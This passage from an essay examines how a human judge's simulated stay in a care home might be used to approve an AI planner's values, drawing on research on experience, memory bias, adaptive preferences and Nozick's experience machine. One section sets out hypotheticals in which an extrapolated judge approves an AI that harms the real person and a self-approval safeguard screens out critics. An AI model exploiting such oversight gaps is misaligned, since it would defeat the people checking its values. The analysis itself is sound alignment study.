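Researchers also disagree about whether small samples explain the whole gap. Wulff and colleagues still found a gap in five of six problems when people's samples closely matched the true odds. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues found in *The reversed description-experience gap* that the pattern reversed once they controlled for sampling biases. This dispute matters less for a week-long preview, because a week is a small sample anyway.

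Small samples could also mislead a judge by exaggerating the difference between two options. In the meta-analysis, the median difference in value was 19% for people who read the odds but about 40% in the outcomes people had sampled. A judge who spends a week in each of two very similar homes may therefore come away with a clear favourite.

Readers misjudge rare events too, often by giving them too much weight. A judge who reads about the unanswered bell may reject a home that is safer than any alternative. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, call description and experience two "powerful but imperfect teachers of risk".

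### Thirty minutes without sight

Some problems are worst at the beginning, when a new resident doesn't know anyone's name, gets lost on the way to lunch and misses their own kitchen. A short preview does little to correct immune neglect, the tendency to overlook our ability to cope when we predict how we will feel. Research on simulated blindness suggests that a preview can even make people more pessimistic about adapting.

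In *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015) had sighted students spend about half an hour blindfolded, pouring water into a glass, sorting coins and finding their way around a building. Other students did the same tasks without a blindfold, watched videos of the simulation or heard an explanation of it. Everyone then rated how well the average blind person could do various jobs, live alone and walk around downtown, compared with the average sighted person.

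The blindfolded students gave lower ratings than the other students in both of the team's experiments, by 0.55 and 0.38 standard deviations. On average across the two experiments, 52% of the blindfolded students thought blind people were less able to live independently in their own home, compared with 32% of the others. The blindfolded students also thought blind people felt more fear, anger and confusion in daily life, and they expected to adapt to blindness more slowly and less completely themselves.

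This is one of the few experiments to compare a first-person simulation with a video and a spoken description, and the simulation probably produced the least accurate beliefs. The team did not measure how well blind people do these things, so the evidence on accuracy is indirect. In *The Perils of Playing Blind*, Silverman, a psychologist and member of the National Federation of the Blind, cites a survey of 500 blind adults whose average life satisfaction was well above the midpoint of the scale. A blindfold shows people what it is like to become blind suddenly and without training, but blind people live most of their lives after learning other ways of doing things.

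The same distortion in a care home preview can be put into a simple model. Suppose a move lowers a resident's well-being by 3 points at first but eventually raises it by 1, and that the gap between the two closes exponentially with a time constant of 30 days:

effect on day t = 1 − 4e^(−t/30)

Over the first week, the average effect is −2.6. It turns positive only after about 42 days, and the average over the first year is +0.7. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones were similar, a judge would reject the home after a short stay even though residents would come to prefer it. A judge could also wrongly approve a home where the food and company are pleasant at first but become tedious later.

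Starting the preview in the sixth month would not solve the problem. The staff would greet the judge as an old friend, but the judge would still not know anyone's name or how to get to the lunchroom.

A hard first week can also lead to false approvals. Silverman describes a preschool aide who tried a wheelchair to better understand a boy with cerebral palsy. Afterwards she began helping him with things he had already shown he could do, such as pushing his own chair. A judge who has spent a week fumbling with buttons in a simulated 85-year-old body may similarly approve a planner that has staff dress everyone, including residents who can dress themselves.

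Simulations do have benefits. In a 1972 experiment that Silverman also describes, students who spent 25 minutes crossing their campus in a wheelchair felt more empathy for people with physical impairments than students who walked. Four months later, the wheelchair group was still more willing to help a disabled person. Ma and Mak (2022), in *Meta-analysis of studies on the impact of mobility disability simulation programs*, combined 12 studies of simulations that used wheelchairs or crutches. Fear and anxiety rose sharply in the two studies that measured them, but participants held weaker stereotypes in the three studies with later follow-ups. So a simulation can improve people's attitudes even if it frightens them, but it does not necessarily make their beliefs more accurate.

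Teaching people how to cope may improve accuracy. *Disability Simulations* (Silverman, 2017) describes a session in which therapy students learned to move from a chair into a wheelchair and to make a sandwich with their weaker hand and assistive tools. Afterwards, they rated people with those disabilities as happier and healthier than they had before. This pilot study compared the same students before and after, so some may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. For a care home preview, it suggests giving the judge someone to show them around and enough practice with the walking frame to stop bumping into things.

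### Which utility a verdict expresses

After the stay, the judge has to use a week of experience to decide whether to approve the AI's values. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish two relevant meanings of utility. Experienced utility, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word, is how pleasant or painful something is. Most economists now mean decision utility, which is how much weight an outcome has in someone's choices.

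Decision utility can differ from experienced utility, as in the example of a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. Both have the same decision utility for him, but the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

The paper goes on to distinguish several more kinds of utility, and a preview of a care home involves all of them.

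| Kind of utility | Meaning | In the simulated week |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | Pleasure or distress at one moment | How the judge feels while waiting for the nurse |
| Total | Instant utility added up over time | The whole week, with every moment included |
| Remembered | How good or bad a period seems afterwards | How the judge rates the week on leaving |
| Predicted | Beliefs about how an outcome will feel | What the judge expects of a second year there |
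| Decision | Weight in a choice | The verdict |

Total utility follows from three conditions. Adding a neutral stretch of time changes nothing, improving any moment never makes the whole period worse, and replacing one part of the period with a better part makes the whole better. Kahneman and colleagues prove that these conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks periods by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and equals zero when u is zero. It follows that adding more pain to a painful episode can never improve it.

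People's memories break this rule. In a 1993 experiment that the paper describes, 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Of the 21 people whose pain had clearly eased during the extra time, 17 chose the longer trial.

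The usual explanation is the peak-end rule, by which people judge a past episode roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its end. They give little or no weight to how long the episode lasted, which is called duration neglect. Patients at a Toronto hospital rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. Their later ratings of the whole procedure correlated 0.67 with the peak-end average but only 0.03 with the procedure's length, even though some procedures took much longer than others.

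Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, used this effect in a trial with 682 patients. For a random half, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place after finishing the examination. This was uncomfortable but, for many, less painful than what had come before. These patients ranked the procedure at 4.1 on average among eight unpleasant experiences, with eight as the worst, compared with 4.6 for the others. They were also somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy in later years (odds ratio 1.41), so the altered memory seems to have affected a medical decision.

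This could distort a ratification. Suppose the judge's mood in one home is −1 on five lonely days, +6 on the day of a concert and +4 on the last day, when everyone says goodbye. The daily average is 0.7, but the average of the peak and the last day is 5. In another home the judge's mood is +3 every day, so both averages are 3. A judge who follows the peak-end rule will prefer the first home. Duration neglect could also hide understaffing, because a long wait for help may leave much the same memory as a short one.

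This example probably exaggerates the danger for a stay as long as a week. The episodes in the Toronto and cold-water studies were short and uniformly unpleasant. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a large peak-end effect (a correlation of 0.58), but the simple average of an experience predicted people's later ratings about as well.

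For longer periods, average mood may predict people's later ratings better than peaks and endings do. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of whole days and of holidays lasting 2 to 16 days. In both, average mood best predicted how people rated the period afterwards. But *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) sampled the everyday moods of 1,889 people and found that peaks and endings had a disproportionate influence on how they later judged the period. The size of the effect depended on how researchers worded the question.

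A verdict after a preview expresses decision utility, and it rests on the judge's memory of the week and a prediction about the years after it. If the aim is residents' well-being, the judge should estimate total utility over those years. Someone who has only read a description relies on prediction alone, which avoids the errors of memory but leaves them no first-hand experience to draw on. Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to cases in which people have already decided that pleasure and pain are the right criterion. Pleasure and pain are only one of several criteria for approving a care planner.

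### Getting more from a limited stay

The simplest way to handle rare events is to tell the judge how often each episode would occur. For example, the judge could read in a caption that the night with no nurse happens once in 200 nights. However, these odds are only as good as the forecast, and the judge may still give more weight to what they saw than to what they read.

A developer can also stage rare events on purpose, using search algorithms like those described earlier to find revealing cases. This distorts the sample in the opposite direction. One bad night in a simulated week makes the event look almost 29 times as common as it is. The developer can correct for this by having the judge score each kind of day separately and then weighting the scores by frequency. If an ordinary day scores +2 and a day with the unanswered bell scores −30, the raw average for the week is −2.6, but the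 weighted average is

0.995 × 2 + 0.005 × (−30) = 1.84.

Statisticians use the same idea, called importance sampling, to study rare events without waiting for them. It works only for events that someone has thought of or that the search can find. The judge may also believe that a home must never leave a frightened person alone until morning, in which case a good average is irrelevant.

Asking the judge for ratings during the stay avoids much of the memory problem. Hourly ratings over seven 16-hour days would give 112 data points, none of which depends on remembering the whole week. Kahneman and colleagues report that giving ratings during an episode has little or no effect on how people judge it afterwards. They also suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average.

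The ratings are most useful if the judge sees them before deciding. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, people who chose between records of a long and a short painful trial almost always picked the short one. When they rated such records one at a time, most made the usual mistake. A developer could therefore show the judge's hourly ratings for two homes side by side. Warning the judge about the peak-end rule might not be enough. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, says it is unclear whether the effect would persist in patients who knew why their procedure was being prolonged.

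Hourly ratings can't correct for the shock of arrival, because however accurate they are, they cover only the first week. To get past the shock, the judge needs a longer stay, ideally with some help settling in. Length alone may not be enough. Ma and Mak found no significant link between the length of a simulation and its effect on stereotypes, though with only 12 studies they could easily have missed one. People training to teach blind people to travel get a much more thorough introduction. Silverman reports that for one American certificate, they complete at least 400 hours of immersion training, usually alongside blind students, before their coursework begins.

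In the simple model of adaptation, a six-week stay would be just long enough for the effect of the move to turn positive, but the chance of seeing a fault that occurs on one day in 200 would still be only 19%. A developer who can extend the stay should therefore use the extra weeks mainly to let the judge settle in, and should stage rare events rather than wait for them.

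## How living through an outcome changes the person who judges it

A longer stay gives the judge time to settle in, but settling in also changes them somewhat. Suppose Ruth, a 50-year-old judge, begins six simulated weeks in the care home wanting above all to be left alone. By the end she looks forward to the nurse's knock, and she approves the planner. She may have learned something about company that a written description could not have taught her. But the stay may also have made her like being checked on, in which case it helped produce her approval.

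### Whoever has tried both

Philosophers in a long tradition would side with the experienced Ruth. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that if nearly everyone who knows two pleasures prefers one of them, that one is better. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces a family of theories back to this test. Henry Sidgwick wrote that a person's good is what they would desire with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. In 1979 Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

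Full-information accounts hold that a person's good is what they would want for themselves if fully informed about their possible lives. A preview is the closest practical substitute for the first-hand knowledge these accounts require, so it shares some of their problems.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how the theory grew more demanding as each version ran into trouble.

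| Something is good for me if | Problem |
|---|---|
| I want it | I may want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects |
| I would want it if I knew all about it and its consequences | Facts about two films don't tell me how each would affect me |
| I would want it if I had also lived every life open to me and reasoned well about them | That person may love proving theorems, while I am a labourer who never learned mathematics |
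| That person would want me, as I am, to want it | It is unclear how they should adjust their own wishes to suit me |

In the last version, which the philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986, the informed self advises the actual self. An informed self who has learned to appreciate fine wine may want it for himself but not recommend it to an actual self who can't taste the difference. Shemmer objects that if the adviser adjusts for what the actual person would enjoy, the theory relies on the idea of well-being it is meant to explain. The objection matters less in a ratification, where nobody has to define well-being. Following Railton, one could ask Ruth whether she would want this home for the people who will live there, instead of whether she has come to like it herself.

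### Three ways to inform a judge

In 1994, Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that no judge could gain the knowledge these accounts require. A judge could try to gain it in three obvious ways.

Some experiences teach things that a report can't convey to someone who has had nothing like them, so a judge who relies on reports may not know what a life is like, even if the reports are accurate. Ruth, for example, can read that a resident loses four friends a year and still have little idea what the fourth funeral is like.

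The judge could instead live each life in turn, remembering the earlier ones, but then the earlier lives would affect the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has already experienced several of their possible first kisses can't experience the next as a person who had never kissed anyone would. If Ruth stays first in a home with a locked door and then in an open one, the open door may feel like a release. In the opposite order, the locked door may feel like a prison, or the open one may seem careless in retrospect. And only her first stay can show her what it is like to be new to care.

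Finally, someone could wipe the judge's memory between lives. Every move into care would then feel like her first, but each verdict would come from a judge who remembered living in only one home, and somebody would have to combine the verdicts. Giving Ruth all her memories back at the end would not fully solve the problem, because she would have to weigh the lives from some point of view, and each life may have left her with a different one. Age raises the same difficulty, because the informed Ruth of 50 and the informed Ruth of 85 may disagree, and the theory doesn't settle which of them to ask.

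A developer can't erase a judge's memory of living in a home, but can get much the same information by randomly splitting the judges into two groups. Half stay in home A and read a description of home B, and the other half do the reverse. Then all of them choose between the two homes.

| Judges who stayed in A prefer | Judges who stayed in B prefer | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A is better by the judges' standards |
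| B | B | B is better by the judges' standards |
| A | B | Each home wins its guests over, or both descriptions undersell |
| B | A | Each home puts its guests off, or both descriptions flatter |

When the two groups agree, it doesn't matter much that the stay changed them, because either change leads to the same answer. But pooling their votes hides any disagreement between them. If 70% of each group prefer the home they stayed in, the total is an even split, which looks like indifference even though most of the judges have a favourite.

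The last row resembles a puzzle about marriage in Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. You know that you will wish you were single if you marry, and wish you had married if you don't. Bykvist asks how preferences can set a stable standard of well-being when they change with the choice. More information about marriage would not help, since you already know how you would feel either way.

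### How good the comparison has to be

Sobel's dilemma is a serious problem for a theory that defines a person's good by a perfect comparison of lives, but less serious for a judge who only has to compare a few homes reasonably well. People can still rank ice-cream flavours and have real favourites, even though they taste the last one on a fuller stomach than the first.

Some inconsistency is also manageable. Suppose Ruth can't decide between homes A and B, or between B and C, but clearly prefers A to C. If each home gets two points for winning a comparison and one for a tie, A has three points, B two and C one. This ranking follows from her one clear preference, so she doesn't have to decide the close comparisons.

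In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends theories based on informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgement. He distinguishes these from theories based on people's actual preferences, and calls untenable those based on ideal preferences, which people would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities. Fumagalli argues that information comes in degrees, and that how much a person needs can reasonably depend on the person and the choice.

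Norlin (1995) had similarly argued, in a review of the philosopher Connie Rosati's attack on full-information accounts, that her arguments have less force if "full information" means everything a person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. Sobel himself still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being in 2009, though he admitted that serious objections remained.

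These replies lower the standard to one a real judge might meet, but a stay can still change the judge. Asking a narrower question can limit the damage. Ruth's answer to "How did that afternoon feel?" depends less on her ideals than her answer to "Is this a good way to live?" Two people who disagree about the value of independence could live through the same afternoon and both report that it was lonely. Ruth's ratings during the stay should therefore be easier to interpret than her final verdict, although they don't cover privacy, honesty or fairness.

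### Why anyone should listen to their informed self

Even a well-informed version of a person may lack authority over the actual person. Norlin explains Rosati's objection with the example of someone who freely points out their friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts, the person's informed self has to empathise with the friends. If the actual person has no such empathy, they may not care what their informed self wants, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them would want it.

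Don Loeb raised a similar worry in 1995. In a passage Fumagalli quotes, Loeb argues that the informed counterpart would be so different from the actual person that "it is hard to see how his motivations" could bear on that person's good.

Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change your tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is very hard to imagine.

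Several philosophers have answered the objection about authority. The objection relies on internalism, the view that something can be good for a person only if they are capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) examined Rosati's five arguments for internalism and concluded that none works. Rosati also complains that the theory identifies people with their current motivations, although their ideals may conflict with these. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by counting a person's ideals among their motivations. As Shemmer points out, Rosati herself allowed that an informed self can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person seek a wider view.

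That condition is useful for previews. Ruth entered the simulation to find out whether people could live well in the home. If she reports afterward that residents wait an hour for help with the toilet, her earlier self has good reason to listen. The case is different if her stay has mainly given her a new outlook. Shemmer imagines an informed self who converts to a religion, where the information permits the conversion but doesn't require it. The convert wants his actual self to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the actual self to do so merely because the convert wants it.

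Shemmer therefore suggests that an adviser's advice has to be justifiable, at least to someone the person has good reason to trust. A developer could apply this by having Ruth explain her verdict to a trusted colleague who didn't go through the preview. The colleague would easily accept "Nobody spoke to me from Tuesday to Friday" as a reason, but would need more support for "I now see that old people don't need privacy."

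The requirement isn't enough on its own. Shemmer thinks that what an adviser could justify in this way doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by well-being. The requirement is also in tension with the purpose of a preview, which is to teach things that are hard to put into words. But the colleague can accept Ruth's loneliness as evidence without feeling it himself, as long as he believes that she felt it and that something about the home caused it.

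### Finding a taste or making one

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why a theory that bases a person's good on their desires should prefer informed desires to actual ones. Sobel's reply summarises Enoch's example of a watch. Charging the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a weak battery could not make the reading wrong, so accuracy would be no reason to charge it.

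Enoch's challenge, applied to ratification, is whether a preview reveals a judge's values or creates them. If Ruth's values exist before the stay, a better preview can reveal them more accurately. If her verdict creates them, it is hard to see what would make one preview better than another, since her values would match her verdict whichever preview she had.

Sobel answers with the example of an ice-cream tasting. A careful organiser has the tasters cleanse their palates between flavours, makes sure they are equally hungry each time, varies the order and checks that no one has just brushed their teeth. The organiser can do all this without any idea which flavour should win. These precautions give the tasters a more accurate impression of each flavour, and the flavour they then like most is the best one for them. In Sobel's view, a desire based on a false picture of something is in a sense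 not really a desire for that thing.

This is the most useful reply for anyone designing a preview, because it separates improving the preview from influencing the verdict. Designers can justify making the simulated nurse less patient if real nurses are less patient, whether or not the change makes Ruth more likely to approve. They could also work without knowing which value specification the preview represents.

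*Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* continues the dispute over why theorists privilege some of a person's responses over others. Enoch had already conceded that his objection does not apply to theorists who openly aim to revise our ordinary idea of value. Apart from Enoch's argument, the tasting is also limited because a long stay in a care home may change what the judge likes, while a spoonful of pistachio hardly changes the taster.

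### Becoming someone who likes it

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices in which this change is the main problem. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted all say they love it and would never go back, but they are judging it as vampires. You can't tell from their enthusiasm whether becoming one would be good for you as you are now.

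Paul concludes that people can't make such choices rationally by forecasting how much they will enjoy the result. They can only decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like, including who they will become.

Previews could separate the new knowledge in a transformative experience from the changed preferences. A short stay may teach Ruth a good deal about assisted bathing while leaving her preferences mostly intact. She would then know more but still judge by her old preferences, which is what someone who distrusts the vampires would want. A longer stay may change her preferences more and make her approval more like the vampires'. But after a short stay she may miss some of what is good about a life, because it may be visible only to people whose preferences have changed.

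People may also come to want whatever they can get. The social theorist Jon Elster analysed these adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen has warned that very deprived people may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting, so their contentment is poor evidence that they live well.

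Suppose Walter arrives at the home insisting on doing up his own buttons. A year later he likes having a carer dress him and would vote to keep the planner. He may have found that buttons took half an hour each morning and that he would rather spend the time in the garden. Or staff may have been too rushed to let him try, and he gradually stopped wanting what he couldn't have. Walter would give the same verdict in both cases, and he might not know which was true.

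Elster's work suggests checking whether people still make the same choice when they are free to do otherwise. If they do, a lack of alternatives is less likely to explain it. The home could give Walter a month of unhurried mornings, with practice and a shirt that is easier to button, and then ask him again. If he still wants help, his preference deserves more trust. This check is imperfect because he may have lost the skill after a year without doing up buttons, so the option may not be quite the one he gave up.

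Treating every such change as suspect would also be a mistake. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected that the idea of adaptive preferences makes it too easy to dismiss disabled people who say their lives are good. As earlier sections described, healthy people tend to underestimate how good those lives are. If they discounted all contrary testimony as adaptation, nothing could correct their error. Walter's contentment should count as evidence unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, such as a rota under which he never had the chance to dress himself.

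### A veto for the past

Accepting only the judgment of people who haven't lived through an outcome also has dangers. When Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, he imagined showing the America of 2000, including *The Matrix* and the dancers on MTV, to Americans of 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended. Others would be horrified that federal law had imposed on every state what they saw as a few people's opinion. Yudkowsky supposed that even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and that some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there.

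Yudkowsky concludes that something about a much better future is guaranteed to horrify people today, because moral progress would change things they now take for granted. If he is right, a judge who has not changed will reject some sound value specifications, most often when the AI has understood people's deeper values better than the judge has.

The example is persuasive partly because of whose reactions it describes. An enslaved person in 1800 would hardly have needed a preview to see the point of abolition. Many of those who were horrified had something to lose, or had never listened to the people with most to gain, so living in the past doesn't fully explain their mistake. A few months in 2000 might have got them used to interracial marriage, but time in a future with real injustices could get a visitor used to those too, so losing one's horror at something is weak evidence that the horror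 was wrong.

Yudkowsky describes how far a judge has changed in terms of distance, meaning how hard it would be to explain a wish to the person's present self. At a short distance, the person would readily agree after an explanation. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious. At a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible.

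He also suggested treating approval and warning differently as distance grows. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. This is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it all. The AI should be slow to act on a distant "yes" and listen carefully for a distant "no". (Within the same essay, Yudkowsky demoted the surrounding rules about influence to features that an AI's starting design need not include.)

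For Ruth, this asymmetry means taking a "no" after a long stay seriously even if she struggles to explain it, but asking for reasons if she comes out with a surprising "yes". That would reduce false approvals, but it would also reject more specifications that are sound. It would not stop the judges of 1800 from rejecting the America of 2000, because they said "no" without having lived in it.

### A computed judge

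One response to both dangers is to have a program work out what Ruth would think if she were wiser and better informed, and to use that as the verdict. This extrapolated Ruth would be less easily shocked than a person from the past, and nobody would have to spend months in a simulation.

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that the extrapolated person may fail to protect the original. In its main thought experiment, designers try to extrapolate a man called Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is, so their program produces a mind that resembles Steve but isn't human. This mind is intelligent enough to understand exactly what has gone wrong. But because it knows it isn't human, it feels uneasy about interfering with anything humans have started, and it approves an AI that will harm Steve. Steve doesn't object either, because he doesn't understand the flaw.

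Requiring the extrapolated mind to approve of the method that produced it is an obvious safeguard, but it could backfire, as the essay's second case shows. In that case, a mind called Dave approves of any extrapolation method that turns people into Dave. The safeguard would let Dave through and might exclude a version of Steve who had noticed a problem with the method. If the designers made the same mistake in the AI's goals as in the extrapolation, the safeguard would remove the minds most likely to catch it.

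These cases show what could happen, not how likely it is, and the first relies on a rather particular scruple. The shared mistake is the more realistic danger. Suppose one company builds both the care planner and the program that ages Ruth to 85 on the assumption that old people mostly want peace and quiet. The planner will design a quiet home, and the computed Ruth will be delighted with it. But the real Ruth has no particular reason to defer to an old woman the company made up, which is Rosati's and Loeb's worry in a practical form. People can at least question a living judge who has changed, and compare what she says now with what she said before she went in.

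### Before, just after and long after

To make that comparison, a developer should ask Ruth for a verdict at least three times: after she reads the description, when she leaves the simulation, and some months after she returns to her ordinary life. She should write down each verdict and her reasons for it, because in Stockholm, residents' later reports of how their opinion had changed did not match what they had said at the time.

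| Before | Just after | Months later | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Ruth learned something the description had not conveyed, or her tastes changed for good |
| No | Yes | No | She got used to the home and then unused to it, or left in a good mood that faded |
| Yes | No | Yes | The shock of arrival coloured her verdict, or she has forgotten how bad it was |
| Yes | No | No | She found a fault that the description hid, or the stay left her with a lasting aversion |

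Every row has two possible explanations, one of which supports the second verdict more than the other does, so the pattern alone can't show which verdict is right. The last verdict isn't automatically right either, because although it is free of the mood of the final day, it relies on an older memory. A verdict that keeps changing mainly shows that the developer should not act on any one version of it yet.

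What matters most is whether Ruth's beliefs about the home changed or whether her tastes did. Suppose she values a home by multiplying how much independence and company it offers by how much she cares about each. Before the stay she gives independence a weight of 9 and company a weight of 4, and from the description she expects the home to score 2 for independence and 6 for company:

9 × 2 + 4 × 6 = 42

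During the stay she discovers that the home really scores 4 and 8. Her weights also shift, to 5 for independence and 8 for company:

5 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 84

To see how much of the rise comes from learning, the developer can combine her new beliefs with her old weights:

9 × 4 + 4 × 8 = 68

Learning accounts for 26 points and changed tastes for the other 16. If Ruth approves any home that scores at least 60, what she learned is enough to justify the new verdict by her original standards. If she requires 75, she would still reject the home by her original standards even with all the facts, and she approves it only because her tastes also changed.

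A developer can check whether Ruth's tastes have shifted by asking her, before and after the stay, to choose between other homes she has never visited, with their scores stated. If she gives up more independence for the same amount of company after the stay, her weights have changed. The developer can also tell people who did not stay what she found out. If they change their minds too, the facts alone probably explain her change. Real attitudes don't divide neatly into facts learned and tastes changed, but the difference does show up outside philosophy. In Stockholm, support for the congestion charge stayed high after belief in its benefits had fallen back, which suggests that learning was not the only cause of that support.

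When the verdict depends on tastes, the developer doesn't need to choose between the two Ruths, because neither will live in the home. The developer can weigh the facts Ruth discovered as the future residents would, after checking, as with Walter's buttons, that those residents have had a real chance to want something else.

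## The experience machine and what experience cannot check

However long Ruth stays in the simulated home, she can learn only what a resident could notice. Suppose a resident, Nora, plays dominoes every afternoon with her friend Leonard. In one home Leonard is a retired postman, and in another he is a machine that the planner uses to keep Nora company, though she believes he is human. If the machine is good enough, Nora's afternoons feel the same in both homes, and so would Ruth's simulated ones. Whether Ruth has missed anything important depends on whether a life can be better or worse without feeling any different.

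### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You would choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. While inside, you would believe that everything was really happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life.

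Nozick expected people to refuse, for three reasons. They want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but nothing about someone who has spent years in a tank makes them brave or kind. And the machine confines them to a reality that other people made.

He then imagined further machines that would supply what the first one lacked. A transformation machine would turn you into the kind of person you wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that you would have produced yourself. These disturbed him too, because they would live people's lives for them. *Yes, we can! But should we?*, a 2026 paper on devices that recreate experiences, similarly argues that people may not get what they were pursuing from either a feeling or a result. A resident who wants to knit a blanket for a grandchild may not be satisfied with the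 feeling of having knitted one, or with a blanket that arrives by post.

In 1989 Nozick returned to the subject and said he did not object to trying the machine for a while, since a short spell might teach you something or change you in a way that helps later. A preview is this kind of use. He also asked readers whether they would want their children to have happy lives that depended on deceptions the children never discovered, such as friends who secretly sneered at their work. Nora's friendship with the mechanical Leonard is a milder case of this.

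### From a refusal to a claim about value

Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, sets out the argument that is supposed to lead from a claim about choices, that most people would refuse the machine, to a claim about what is good for people, that more than experience matters. The argument targets experientialism, the view that only mental states make a life good or bad for the person living it. Hedonism is the version of this view in which only pleasure and pain count.

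1. If experientialism is true, most people who consider the machine will want to sign up.
2. Most people do not want to sign up.
3. Therefore experientialism is false.

The first premise is the weaker one. Hedonists hold that the machine would be best for you, but this doesn't imply that you would choose it, because people also want things that do them no good. Hawkins would refuse because people in the machine never learn what happens to those they love, and would want to know even if the knowledge were harmful. Setting such motives aside requires knowing which desires concern a person's own good. That takes a theory of well-being, which the argument was supposed to help us choose.

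According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. On this version, many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is valuable. The strength of this inference depends on how well other explanations account for people's refusals to enter the machine.

### Asking people who are already inside

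The main rival explanation is status quo bias, which came up earlier as a possible reason why opinion in Stockholm changed on the road toll. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers argued that this bias explains refusals to enter the machine better than a love of reality does. Someone considering Nozick's offer has to give up the life they have, and they might be just as reluctant to leave the machine if they already lived in it.

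The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, and to decide whether to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education describes three versions of the scenario, in which students were told nothing about their real life, that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, or that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

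In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove status quo bias instead of reversing it. Students advised a stranger, Boris, on whether to live in a machine or in reality. He had unknowingly spent half his life in each, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Neither life was the status quo, and the students were not choosing for themselves. Another group answered Nozick's original question.

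Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but made the two lives equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked Americans online about a clearer version of Nozick's offer. In the version given to a second group, all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

| Situation | Chose or advised the machine | People |
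|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 offer | 16% | 79 |
| Already inside, with a prison cell outside | 87% | 24 |
| Already inside, with an unknown life outside | 46% | 24 |
| Already inside, with riches in Monaco outside | 50% | 24 |
| Boris, with far more enjoyment in the machine | 55% | 77 |
| Boris, with equal happiness in both | 10% | 81 |
| Clearer version of Nozick's offer | 42% | 140 |
| The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 68% | 101 |

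Half of the people asked to imagine leaving a machine for a real life in Monaco chose to stay. If a love of reality explained why people refuse to enter the machine, most people already inside should want to leave, especially for Monaco. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes such choices largely to status quo bias and risk aversion, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

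De Brigard's experiment is weak support for such a general claim. With 24 people in a group, a result of 50% could reflect a true figure anywhere from about 31% to 69%. He didn't ask his students Nozick's own question, so the comparison relies on other samples. The often quoted figure of 13% who would leave the machine comes from the group for whom leaving meant going to prison. Rowland adds that reversing the question doesn't remove the status quo bias, because the bias now favors the machine.

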